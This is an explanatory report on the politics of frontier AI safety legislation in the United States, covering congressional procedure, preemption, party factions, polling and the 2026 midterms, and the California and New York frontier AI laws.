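# The politics of AI safety legislation in the United States: parties, the White House and the 2026 midterm elections

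## How an AI safety bill becomes US law and who can stop it

AI safety legislation aims to prevent catastrophic harm from the most capable AI systems, such as mass deaths from a chemical or biological weapon, a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or an AI system escaping human control. Lawmakers and companies call these systems frontier models. Each bill sets its own definition of them, usually based on the computing power used to train a model or on its developer's costs or revenue. AI safety legislation does not include laws on deepfakes, children's chatbots or data centers. By early December 2026, California, New York and Illinois had passed frontier AI laws, but Congress had not.

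The Washington think tank CSIS, in *Toward a Federal Framework*, compared six state bills with a European code, a set of international commitments and a proposal from the AI company Anthropic. The current state bills set the bar for catastrophe high, at more than 50 or 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. Across state and federal bills, the same tools recur:

- Published safety plans. A developer writes down which dangers it looks for and what it will do about them, then publishes the plan, often with commercial secrets blacked out. All nine texts that CSIS compared include this.
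- Incident reports. A developer tells the government about a serious failure by a deadline, which is 72 hours in New York's RAISE Act (the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act).
- Outside audits. An independent body, or third-party evaluator, tests the models or checks that the developer follows its own plan. The FRONTIER Act, the main bipartisan House bill of 2026, would require an audit every year, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), one of its two lead sponsors.
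- Testing before release. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have made developers of the largest models test them first, as Congress's own research staff explain in the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025).
- Shutdown duties. A developer has to keep the ability to switch a model off. The AI Kill Switch Act of July 2026 would also let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026).
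- Liability. Victims or a state's attorney general can sue the developer. Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would allow federal suits when an AI system causes harm by conduct that would be unlawful for a person, as the National Law Review (2026) describes it.
- Licensing. A developer needs the government's permission before it may build or release a model. OpenAI called for this in 2023, and one current Democratic proposal would give AI firms a federal charter like a bank's.

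### From committee to the president's desk

The House of Representatives, with 435 members, and the Senate, with 100, must both pass the same text before a bill reaches the president. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025) describes the stages a bill goes through, and somebody can stop it at each one.

A new bill normally goes first to the committee that covers its subject. The committee's chair, always a member of the majority party, picks which bills get a hearing or a markup, the meeting where members amend a bill and vote on sending it to the full chamber. Committees receive far more bills than they can work on, and a chair can block a bill by leaving it off the agenda.

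The majority party's leaders decide which bills reach the House floor. They can use a fast procedure that allows 40 minutes of debate and no amendments but requires a two-thirds vote. Or they can ask the Rules Committee, where the majority outnumbers the minority nine to four, to set terms for that particular bill, which then needs only a simple majority to pass. A Speaker who opposes a bill can usually stop it by not scheduling it.

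In the Senate, a simple majority cannot end debate on most questions. Opponents can therefore filibuster a bill, which means preventing a final vote on it or threatening to do so. To overcome a filibuster, 16 senators must sign a motion to limit debate, and 60 must vote for it two session days later. After up to 30 more hours of debate, the bill needs only a simple majority to pass. This process lets 41 senators block a bill that the majority supports. A special procedure exempts certain budget bills from the filibuster.

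Under unanimous consent, a senator asks the Senate to take up or pass a bill at once, and the request succeeds if nobody objects. This saves days of floor time, but it also lets any senator block the request. In September 2026, Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned to offer a shutdown measure that would need the whole Senate's support to advance, according to the news agency AP.

If the House and Senate pass different versions, they trade amendments or appoint negotiators until both chambers pass the same text. The president then has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto the bill. If the president does neither, the bill becomes law, unless Congress has adjourned in a way that prevents the president from returning it, in which case it fails. Overriding a veto requires two-thirds of those voting in each chamber.

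Congress rarely overrides vetoes, so it usually has to accommodate the president long before a bill reaches his desk. A president's known opposition can persuade a committee chair or Speaker that a vote is a waste of time, so the veto affects more bills than the president actually vetoes. AP described House Speaker Mike Johnson as largely deferring to the White House on AI in September 2026, months before any AI safety bill could have reached President Donald Trump's desk.

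### Must-pass bills and the lame-duck session

A bill that can't pass on its own may pass as part of another. Congress passes certain "must-pass" bills almost every year, chiefly the defense authorization act (NDAA) and the laws that fund the government. Members attach unrelated measures to them, which the Senate's loose rules on amendments make easier. Members have introduced hundreds of bills that mention AI since 2017, but Congress had enacted fewer than 30 by May 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service. Nearly half of those were provisions in defense or spending laws. The broadest, the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, passed as part of a defense act and set up a coordinating office and an advisory committee. None of these laws gave an agency broad power to regulate AI or banned any use of it.

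Must-pass bills do not always pass on time. The House passed the defense bill for 2027 in July 2026, but a Senate vote to begin debate on it failed the same month, and by mid-November the two chambers had still not agreed on a text, according to The Rio Times' *What a Lame-Duck Congress Can Still Pass* (2026).

That left it for the lame-duck session, the weeks between a November election and January 3, when the outgoing Congress, including members who have just lost, still has full powers. Both chambers have held such a session after every election since 2000. The Congressional Research Service's *Lame Duck Sessions of Congress, 1935-2024 (74th-118th Congresses)* (2026) counts 49 regular spending acts and 26 stopgaps from these sessions between 2000 and 2024.

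WilmerHale's *Lame Duck, High Stakes* (2026) predicted that Republicans would feel more pressure to act before January if they lost either chamber. In September, Democrats seemed ready to wait on AI because they expected to control at least one chamber soon, according to WYSO's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*. Floor time is also short. Political Wire's *Congress Strains to Finish Lame-Duck Business* (2026) quoted a Politico list of pending business that included the defense bill, college athletics and a ban on stock trading by members, but no AI safety bill.

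A bill expires if it has not become law by the end of the Congress in which it was introduced. A sponsor who wants to try again must reintroduce it in the next Congress, and it goes back to committee. The FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act both date from July 2026, so they had less than six months to become law.

### The two-year calendar

A Congress lasts two years, beginning at noon on January 3 of each odd-numbered year (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), but its working time is much shorter, especially in an election year. Roll Call's *Senate releases its 2026 calendar* (2025) reported that both chambers would be away for nearly all of October and the first week of November 2026. On September 3, Speaker Johnson cut the House's schedule further by canceling votes in the last two weeks of the month, two days after saying he would keep them. That left four days of legislative business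 before the election, according to ABC Audio's *Speaker Johnson, in reversal, cancels House votes, leaving few days in session* (2026). The Senate planned to stay for about three weeks from mid-September, according to Semafor's *House calendar crunch leaves unfinished business* (2026).

Lieu and his Republican co-sponsor Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23. According to ABC News' *Military funding, AI and more* (2026), that was the last day both chambers were in Washington until mid-September. Between then and the election, the House sat for one week around the start of September and then for the four days that Johnson had left on the schedule. No ordinary bill passes both chambers in that time without help from the leadership.

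The main dates of the 119th Congress, with the end of its second session as the U.S. Senate's *2026 Tentative Schedule* planned it, are these:

| Date | Event | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| January 3, 2025 | The 119th Congress begins, with Republicans in control of both chambers | U.S. House of Representatives |
| January 5, 2026 | The second session opens | U.S. Senate |
| September 14, 2026 | Both chambers are back in Washington | ABC News |
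| September 17, 2026 | The House leaves to campaign | ABC Audio |
| November 3, 2026 | Election day; Democrats win both chambers | The Rio Times |
| November 9, 2026 | The House returns for the lame-duck session | ABC Audio |
| December 11, 2026 | Temporary government funding runs out | WilmerHale |
| December 18, 2026 | The Senate's target date for adjournment | U.S. Senate |
| January 3, 2027, noon | The 120th Congress begins and Democrats take over | The Rio Times |

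### Preemption: floors and ceilings

Because several states already have frontier AI laws, a federal bill also has to settle what happens to them. Under the Constitution, federal law overrides conflicting state law, which lawyers call preemption. *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023) distinguishes two forms. Congress can preempt state law expressly in the statute. Courts can also find that Congress implied preemption if federal rules fill a whole field, if nobody could obey both laws, or if the state law obstructs what Congress wanted. A federal AI law could therefore displace some state rules without mentioning the states.

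A federal floor sets a minimum standard that states may exceed. The Clean Water Act works this way, according to the public-health law group ChangeLab Solutions, because it lets states set stricter water standards. A federal ceiling prevents states from going further. The Supreme Court found a ceiling in *Geier v. American Honda*, a car-safety case decided in 2000. Federal rules had deliberately let carmakers choose among several kinds of passive restraint. The Court held that an injured driver could not sue under state law over a missing airbag, because such suits would have removed that choice.

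Supporters of preemption want uniform rules and believe federal agencies have more expertise. Opponents value experiments by the states and think state governments answer more directly to citizens. The FRONTIER Act would create what the office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, its Republican sponsor, calls a "uniform national standard" on catastrophic risk, while Democratic proposals generally treat federal rules as a minimum that states can exceed. The choice matters more than usual because states legislated first. A federal ceiling below California's or New York's law would weaken rules already in force. A moratorium, which would stop states from enforcing their own AI laws for a number of years, could also weaken those rules without putting any federal rule in their place.

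### Who pays and who benefits

The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that small groups with large stakes organize more easily than large groups with small ones. This idea, now standard in political economy, suggests that AI safety bills will be hard to pass. The cost of regulating frontier AI falls on a few companies, each with plenty at stake and the money to lobby. The benefit is a somewhat lower chance of disaster for everybody, and hardly anyone has enough to gain personally to spend much time on it. The American legislative process also favors opponents, who can stop a bill by winning at any one stage.

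If this is how AI politics works, strong bills should fail, weaker ones should pass, and the most burdensome provisions should drop out along the way. CSIS found roughly this pattern in the states. The most demanding bills failed, and the ones that became law resembled what companies already did. The shutdown duty in SB 1047 disappeared from its successors. California and New York both dropped mandatory outside evaluation from their bills before the governors signed them. But lawmakers might also drop a provision because it is unworkable, which would produce the same pattern. Illinois fits the theory less well, because its law does require outside evaluation.

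Some AI companies ask for regulation. In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI all called for more government oversight, and Trump opposed it. A company can have selfish reasons to want regulation, since one national rule is cheaper to follow than fifty state rules, and a large developer can afford compliance work that might put a smaller rival out of business. It may also believe its own warnings. These motives are hard to tell apart, so it is more useful to look at which rules a company supports. Anthropic's proposal to legislators was among the lightest of the nine texts in the CSIS comparison.

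### Federal policy from 2023 to January 2025

The first federal duties on frontier developers came from the White House. In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which gave more than 50 agencies over 100 tasks. It also required developers of the most powerful models to report to the government on how they trained and tested them, under the Defense Production Act, which gives presidents certain powers over industry. The initial threshold for reporting was 10^26 computing operations in training, reportedly more than any model then in use had needed. The order did not require developers to get a license to release a model.

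Biden asked Congress to follow with legislation, and both chambers studied the subject. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, formed a bipartisan working group that held nine forums with outside experts and published a roadmap in May 2024. The roadmap recommended spending at least $32 billion over three years on AI development and safeguards, but AP later observed that little came of it. In December 2024, a bipartisan 24-member House task force made 89 recommendations and advised Congress to proceed incrementally.

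A president can issue an executive order without a vote in Congress, and the next president can revoke it the same way. Trump revoked Biden's AI order on January 20, 2025, the day he took office. That ended the order's reporting requirements, and Congress had passed no law to replace them.

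## How voters and party factions divide over AI risk

Most Americans, including most Republicans and most Democrats, worry about AI and want the government to do more about it, although Democrats are now somewhat more worried. Both parties have politicians who want strict limits on AI and others who want few, and some of the industry's harshest critics come from opposite ends of the political spectrum.

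### Worry about AI in each party

The best evidence on change over time comes from the Pew Research Center. Since 2021 it has asked adults whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. In June 2025 the parties tied. Anderson and Bishop (2025), in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, reported that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited, in a sample of 5,023. The next poll, which Pew Research Center (2026) ran among 3,488 adults in late June 2026, broke the tie. Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) gives the whole series, counting independents with the party they lean toward:

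| Year | Republicans more concerned than excited | Democrats more concerned than excited | More worried party |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | 45% | 31% | Republicans by 14 points |
| 2022 | 45% | 31% | Republicans by 14 |
| 2023 | 59% | 46% | Republicans by 13 |
| 2024 | 55% | 46% | Republicans by 9 |
| 2025 | 50% | 51% | Democrats by 1 |
| 2026 | 49% | 56% | Democrats by 7 |

Republican concern peaked in 2023 and has fallen by 10 points since, while Democratic concern has risen by 10. Most of the change came from liberal Democrats, whose concern rose from 45% to 63% over those three years, and conservative Republicans, whose concern fell by 14 points. Concern among moderates in both parties did not change significantly.

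Several pollsters asked about AI again in September 2026, after leaders of AI companies called for a slowdown. The AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research found that 64% of adults thought AI was developing "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans chose "too fast". CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a survey of 2,051 adults from September 16 to 18, found that most people wanted to slow AI down, very few wanted to stop it completely, and views did not closely follow age or party.

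Candidates probably noticed Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) more than any other poll. It came out five weeks before the election and found that 71% of registered voters preferred candidates who support stricter AI guardrails. In WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026), Quinnipiac analyst Tim Malloy described the question as a choice between someone who wants guardrails and to "slow it down a bit" and someone "more go, go, go". If the questionnaire used similar wording, the second candidate sounds reckless, and few real candidates describe themselves that way. A voter can also prefer the cautious candidate on AI and still vote for the other one.

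Large majorities also favor more regulation of AI. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's 2026 survey, *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, 65% said the government had done "too little" to regulate AI, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgians want government to regulate AI; most oppose data centers* (2026) reports that nearly seven in ten likely voters in Georgia wanted the government to do more to regulate AI, rather than leave companies to regulate themselves. The telephone poll surveyed 1,000 likely voters from October 7 to 15.

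How far apart the parties are depends on the question:

| Opinion | Republicans | Democrats | Source and date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs over 20 years | 68% | 75% | Pew Research Center, June 2026 |
| AI is developing too fast | about half | about three-quarters | Los Angeles Times, September 2026 |
| Government should do more to regulate AI (Georgia) | 61% | 82% | The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, October 2026 |
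| Oppose an AI data center in their own community | 55% | 85% | WSHU, September 2026 |
| Oppose more AI data centers (Georgia) | 47% | 79% | The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, October 2026 |

These polls sampled different groups, so small differences between rows mean little. But the gap between the parties is 7 points on jobs and around 30 on data centers, and sampling is unlikely to explain a difference that large. Republicans and Democrats expect similar harm from AI. They disagree more about whether the government should step in, and most about building data centers, which Trump has promoted.

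### Fear of catastrophe and its place among voters' priorities

AI safety legislation deals with catastrophic risk, but most polls about "regulation" don't specify which danger the rules should address. Polls that do ask about catastrophe get very different answers depending on the wording. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. A Politico poll the same month found that 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity (Goddard, 2026, *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*). But when the magazine The Argument asked 3,008 registered voters between May 29 and June 3 whether AI would *likely* drive humanity extinct, only 27% said it would (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). The events of the summer may explain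 some of the difference, but the change from "could" to "likely" probably explains more.

Voters also worry more about people misusing AI than about AI acting on its own. Quinnipiac found that 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents. A year earlier, 63% of the 2,000 adults surveyed for *AI Safety Toplines* (2025), from the campaign group Demand Progress, agreed that people could soon use AI dangerously. The question gave weapons development and blackmail as examples, so a respondent who feared only blackmail would also have agreed.

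Polls taken before the autumn of 2026 found that AI had low salience, meaning that few voters considered it a top issue. In The Argument's poll, 6% named AI as one of their two top issues, and a quarter of all voters thought AI would likely cause human extinction but did not put it in their top two. Blue Rose Research (2026), which surveyed 8,559 people in January, found that AI ranked 29th of 39 issues, although its importance had risen more than that of any other issue over the past year. AI got much more attention that autumn, so these polls provide a baseline rather than a description of voters on election day.

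When AI affects votes, it often does so through more familiar issues. GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms* (2026) quoted an analyst in March who expected AI to be "background music" in the campaign and to reach voters through data centers, electricity prices and jobs. In AP-NORC's September poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. A politician can therefore respond to anxiety about AI without addressing catastrophic risk. In mid-September the House scheduled a vote on the Ratepayer Protection Act, a bill to protect households from energy costs tied to data centers, according to WKAR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026).

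### Republicans: industry allies, populists and the leadership

The Republicans closest to the technology industry see regulation mainly as a threat to the economy and to America's lead over China. David Sacks, the investor who advised Trump on AI, warned in November 2025 that a "reversal" in AI investment could cause a recession (Weigel, 2025, *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*). Senator Ted Cruz of Texas has argued that regulation could make the country lose its lead.

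Populists and social conservatives distrust the same technology companies. According to the Center for Data Innovation's *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI* (2026), populist conservatives worry about lost jobs, children's exposure to technology and the concentration of corporate power. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri is probably the best known of them in Congress. Michael Toscano of the conservative Institute for Family Studies told Weigel that Trump's AI policy was unpopular because his main adviser represented Big Tech. Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Georgia congresswoman, opposed a ban on state AI laws because she thought states should keep the right to legislate, an argument that would appeal even to a Republican with no view on AI.

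Party leaders have mostly sided with the president. Speaker Mike Johnson said in September 2026 that he supported guardrails, but that companies, not Congress, should police safety. He warned that rushing to regulate would cause the United States to lose the race with China. His view matters more than any populist's because the Speaker decides what reaches the House floor.

A few Republicans have taken up safety bills anyway, including Obernolte (the FRONTIER Act), Moran (the AI Kill Switch Act) and Senator Kennedy (a shutdown measure). They do not fit well in either camp. Obernolte, for example, wants federal rules on catastrophic risk, but as the single national standard that the industry has asked for.

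### Democrats: safety specialists, progressives and moderates

The Democrats who have worked longest on catastrophic risk tend to favor audits, safety plans and incident reports over bans. Two of them, Scott Wiener and Alex Bores, became known for their work in state legislatures. Wiener wrote California's SB 1047 and its successor, SB 53, and Bores wrote New York's RAISE Act. Both announced House campaigns in October 2025, and Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun* treated their races as a test of whether supporting AI safety helps or hurts a candidate. In Congress, Don Beyer of Virginia endorsed a public statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, AI that exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work. Ted Lieu and Lori Trahan are the lead Democrats on the two main bipartisan bills.

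Progressives go further. Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent who sits with the Democrats, and Representative Greg Casar of Texas have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence. Senator Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts backed a pause on advanced AI in September, according to Stan (2026), in *"Hit the brakes": Sanders and Bannon unite on AI*. But progressives worry about different dangers. In the spring of 2026, Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York proposed halting data center construction until Congress passed laws on AI safety, jobs and energy prices. Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* noted that Sanders talked at length about human extinction when they announced the bill, while Ocasio-Cortez used the word "existential" for deepfakes, immigration enforcement and electricity costs. The article concluded that catastrophic risk is a "very junior partner" in the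 coalition against AI, because labor and environmental groups have larger memberships and more lobbyists. Safety provisions could easily be the first thing the coalition gives up if it has to compromise.

Other Democrats worry about losing investment or falling behind China. Senator Mark Warner of Virginia called the data center moratorium "idiocy", according to Political Bytes (2026). The Center for Data Innovation, which favors faster adoption of AI, points to governors Maura Healey of Massachusetts and Gretchen Whitmer of Michigan, who have resisted blanket opposition to data centers. Democrats who welcome data centers can still support AI safety legislation, such as requirements for outside audits of the models trained there. Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, was open to negotiating on the White House's framework for AI legislation when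 most of her party was not.

Democratic leaders were slow to take a position on the Republican effort to block state AI laws. In December 2025 House Minority Leader Hakeem Jeffries avoided taking a side, saying the matter had not reached the leadership. Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks* (2025) contrasted his answer with a Demand Progress poll of 2,257 likely voters, in which 56% of Democrats wanted him and Senate leader Chuck Schumer to fight the effort.

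### What Sanders and Bannon agree on

On September 15, 2026, Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former adviser in Trump's White House, spoke one after the other at the "Pro-Human Assembly" in Washington. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, organized the event, which nearly 300 people attended. Both men attacked AI executives as powerful and untrustworthy. Bannon had signed the superintelligence statement that Beyer endorsed.

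Their remedies had much less in common. Sanders wanted a permanent ban on superintelligence and hoped that Trump and Chinese president Xi Jinping would negotiate a pause on advanced AI at their coming meeting. Bannon wanted to stop the exchange of chips, technology and knowledge with China and to remove Chinese nationals from American laboratories. These plans would be hard to combine, since a treaty needs some cooperation and probably some sharing of technical information to check compliance. The two men came closest on chip exports, because the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill would also have imposed broad export controls. Bannon told the audience that "we're not doomers", while Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described Sanders as siding with the doomers.

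The Center for Data Innovation warns against this populist alliance. It expects a populist majority to favor data center moratoriums, development pauses and heavy taxes on AI companies, and hopes that moderates of both parties will unite around growth and lighter safeguards. Neither coalition has yet shown that it can pass a safety bill. The populists have more anger to draw on, but the moderates may find it easier to agree on a text, because it is easier to compromise on an audit requirement than on a ban.

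### Is AI risk a partisan issue?

Worry about AI is not partisan. Large shares of both parties feel it, and the parties were closer together on Pew's question in 2026 than in 2021, 2022 or 2023. The claim that AI became partisan during 2026 therefore needs some qualification. Democrats have replaced Republicans as the more worried party, but their 7-point lead is half the size of the Republican lead in 2021 and 2022. Pew's question is about AI in daily life, so it doesn't measure whether fear of catastrophe has followed the same path.

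The stronger evidence for polarization concerns China and the parties' reputations. AP-NORC found Republicans more likely than Democrats to consider competition with countries such as China highly important. In Politico's poll, Trump voters especially wanted to keep America's lead, while respondents overall were split on whether to accept falling behind to reduce the risk. Majorities still favored caution in several polls that mentioned a trade-off. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% backed independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". In Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*, a December 2025 poll of 1,001 registered voters, 8 in 10 preferred developing AI carefully over advancing rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China, though Republicans were more likely than Democrats to favor forging ahead. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling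 Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) found that a majority of 2,702 registered voters surveyed in April also preferred stricter rules, even if the US might lose its lead over China. The China argument probably does move some Republicans, and Trump and Johnson make it more often than any other.

Democrats also gained an advantage on the issue. In April, Fox News (2026) found voters almost evenly divided over which party would handle AI better, with 51% choosing the Democrats and 46% the Republicans. By late September, Quinnipiac had the Democrats ahead by 42% to 29%. The two polls are not strictly comparable, because almost everyone in the Fox poll picked a party and 29% of Quinnipiac's voters did not. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats*, published the same month, also gave the Democrats a significant lead. AP-NORC, however, found that few Americans thought either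 party had an advantage. Democrats were well ahead on most issues that autumn, so part of their lead on AI may reflect Trump's unpopularity.

Bill sponsorship suggests less polarization than either the China question or the parties' reputations do. The FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act each have one lead sponsor from each party. The proposals at the extremes each come from one side only. Sanders and his allies wrote the superintelligence ban and the data center moratorium, and Republican Michael Baumgartner of Washington introduced a bill in September 2025 to suspend state AI laws. But sponsors seek a partner from the other party because it makes a bill look more likely to pass, so two sponsors on a House bill are little evidence of how the other 433 members would vote.

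On balance, Americans are not polarized about whether AI is dangerous, and they are only somewhat divided by party over what to give up for safety. They are less divided on these questions than on most national issues, though the division could grow quickly if voters start adopting their party leaders' positions.

### Why agreement among voters does not carry over to Congress

The simplest reason is that a legislator loses very little by ignoring a view that 70% of voters hold but almost none vote on. AI companies, like the concentrated interests in Olson's theory, have much more at stake and follow each legislative vote. In *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails*, the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, an advocacy group, found that 81% of voters in toss-up House districts preferred guardrails and 8% preferred no regulation. A Republican in such a district could read that as a reason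 to support a safety bill, but almost any rule counts as a guardrail, so a bill on chatbots or electricity prices could also satisfy most of those voters.

Voters also agree much more on the goal than on how to reach it. When Fox News asked in December 2025 who should oversee AI, they split between the technology industry (28%), state governments (26%) and Congress (24%), with 11% for the president. Legislators have divided over the similar question of preemption, and the public has given them no clear direction.

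In March 2025, 54% of Republicans but only 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, according to Anderson and Bishop. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) describes the Democrats' greater doubt as a reversal. This is probably because people trust the government more when their own party runs it. A federal safety law would give officials who answer to Trump new powers, such as the shutdown orders in the AI Kill Switch Act, so many of the voters who most want AI regulated may not want this administration to do it.

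Legislators also answer to primary voters, a narrower group than the whole electorate. Pew found that opinion shifted among the most liberal and most conservative Americans. If they are also the most likely to vote in primaries, legislators hear more disagreement than a national poll shows. In AP-NORC's poll, 67% of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, but a Republican legislator who expects a primary challenge cares more about Trump's opinion than the public's.

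Finally, Democrats had a reason to wait for the midterms, which they expected to strengthen them. That reason is gone now that they have won both chambers, but they still have not agreed on a bill. On December 4, AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reported no clear consensus on which ideas could make it into final legislation. Lawmakers had not agreed on whether to override state laws, or even whether the Senate needed a new committee for AI.

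## California and New York: Democrats divided over frontier AI laws

Democrats hold the governor's office and both chambers of the legislature in California and New York, so Republicans there cannot block a bill on their own. Democrats in both states still fought each other over frontier AI laws. Legislators passed bills with strict requirements, but the governors wanted lighter ones, and each eventually signed a law much closer to his or her own position.

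### SB 1047 and Newsom's veto

In February 2024, state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). The final version covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million to train, along with expensive adaptations of them. It was meant to prevent "critical harm", chiefly mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

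Before training a model, a developer would have had to protect it from theft, ensure it could be shut down promptly, and write a safety protocol that set out the developer's tests and the conditions for a shutdown. The bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. From 2026 an outside auditor would have checked compliance every year, and the attorney general could have read the full audit report and sued. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have had to assess whether a customer planned to train a model covered by the bill.

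The state Senate passed an early version of SB 1047 by 32 to 1, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024). Opposition grew over the summer, and legislators softened the bill in August. CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024), which reproduces summaries of the successive versions, shows that they dropped a proposed regulatory division and a requirement that developers certify compliance under penalty of perjury. They also narrowed the ban on risky releases from models that "can" cause critical harm to models that "will". One change made the bill stricter by moving the first audits from 2028 to 2026.

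The Assembly then passed the bill by 48 to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to Wikipedia's article on the act. The other 16 of the Assembly's 80 members did not vote. Overriding a veto in California takes two-thirds of each chamber, which is 54 votes in the Assembly, six more than the bill received there.

OpenAI and Meta opposed the bill, as did several California Democrats in Congress, including Zoe Lofgren and former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi, whose San Francisco seat Wiener later sought. The state's chamber of commerce, CalChamber (2024), argued that the bill would have "stifled AI innovation" and endangered California's place as the industry's global hub.

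Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024, five weeks before the presidential election. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that the state should not wait for a catastrophe, and accepted that California might have to act alone. He objected mainly that the bill selected models by their size and cost. He argued that a small, specialized model might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that large models would face strict rules even when people used them for basic tasks. He wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems can do, and noted that the federal AI Safety Institute was already writing guidance on national security risks.

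### SB 53 and the former opponents who accepted it

Newsom asked a group of academics to study how California should regulate frontier AI. Its leaders were Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the state's Supreme Court, and the computer scientists Fei-Fei Li and Jennifer Tour Chayes. Their final report, published in June 2025, emphasized transparency and incident reporting. The following month, Wiener wrote its findings into a new bill, SB 53. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* suggested that the report had "perhaps" given him the go-ahead.

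SB 53 kept the safety plans, incident reports, whistleblower protections and a proposed public computing cluster. It dropped the shutdown duty, the annual audit, the ban on risky releases and the rules for computing clusters. Only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must make the more detailed disclosures, according to Bloomberg Law's *Newsom Signs First-in-US AI Safety Disclosure Requirements* (2025). Penalties go up to $1 million, according to BillTrack50's summary of the law (2025). For a company just above the revenue threshold, the maximum penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue.

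The state Senate approved the final text by 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), and Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto. The Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) contained an endorsement from the three leaders of the expert group, including Li, who had publicly opposed SB 1047. Anthropic, which had stopped short of endorsing SB 1047, endorsed SB 53. The company said it would prefer federal rules, but that AI progress would not wait for Washington.

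These companies and experts had less to object to this time, because SB 53 fits the pattern CSIS found among the state laws that passed and stays close to existing practice. New York's legislature later acknowledged, in the opening findings of its own law, that the major developers publish safety frameworks voluntarily. A company that already publishes one loses little from such a law and gains some assurance that its competitors must do the same. Groups that campaign for stricter rules also settled for the lighter bill. The California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), a staff analysis, lists Encode and the Secure AI Project among the organizations behind the bill.

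### New York's RAISE Act

Assemblymember Alex Bores and state senator Andrew Gounardes introduced the RAISE Act in March 2025. As first written, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) required a yearly outside audit and protected employees who reported dangers. It set fines as a share of what a developer had spent on computing, up to 5% for a first violation and 15% for later ones. The legislature removed the audit and the employee protections before it passed the bill in June, when the governor had not yet asked for any changes.

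The version that the New York State Senate (2025) passed still went well beyond SB 53. It barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. It also required them to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. Two of the bill's Senate sponsors, George Borrello and Anthony Palumbo, were Republicans, whereas SB 53 had only Democratic sponsors.

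New York governors can negotiate "chapter amendments", which are changes that the legislature agrees to make to a bill (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*). Governor Kathy Hochul used this process to propose replacing the entire text of the RAISE Act with nearly the exact wording of California's SB 53, according to City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). She treated this as her best offer, but the sponsors could not accept it, and the talks stalled for a while.

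Hochul signed the act on December 19, on condition that the legislature amend it, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes. In her approval memo, she objected that the original imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amendments on March 27, 2026.

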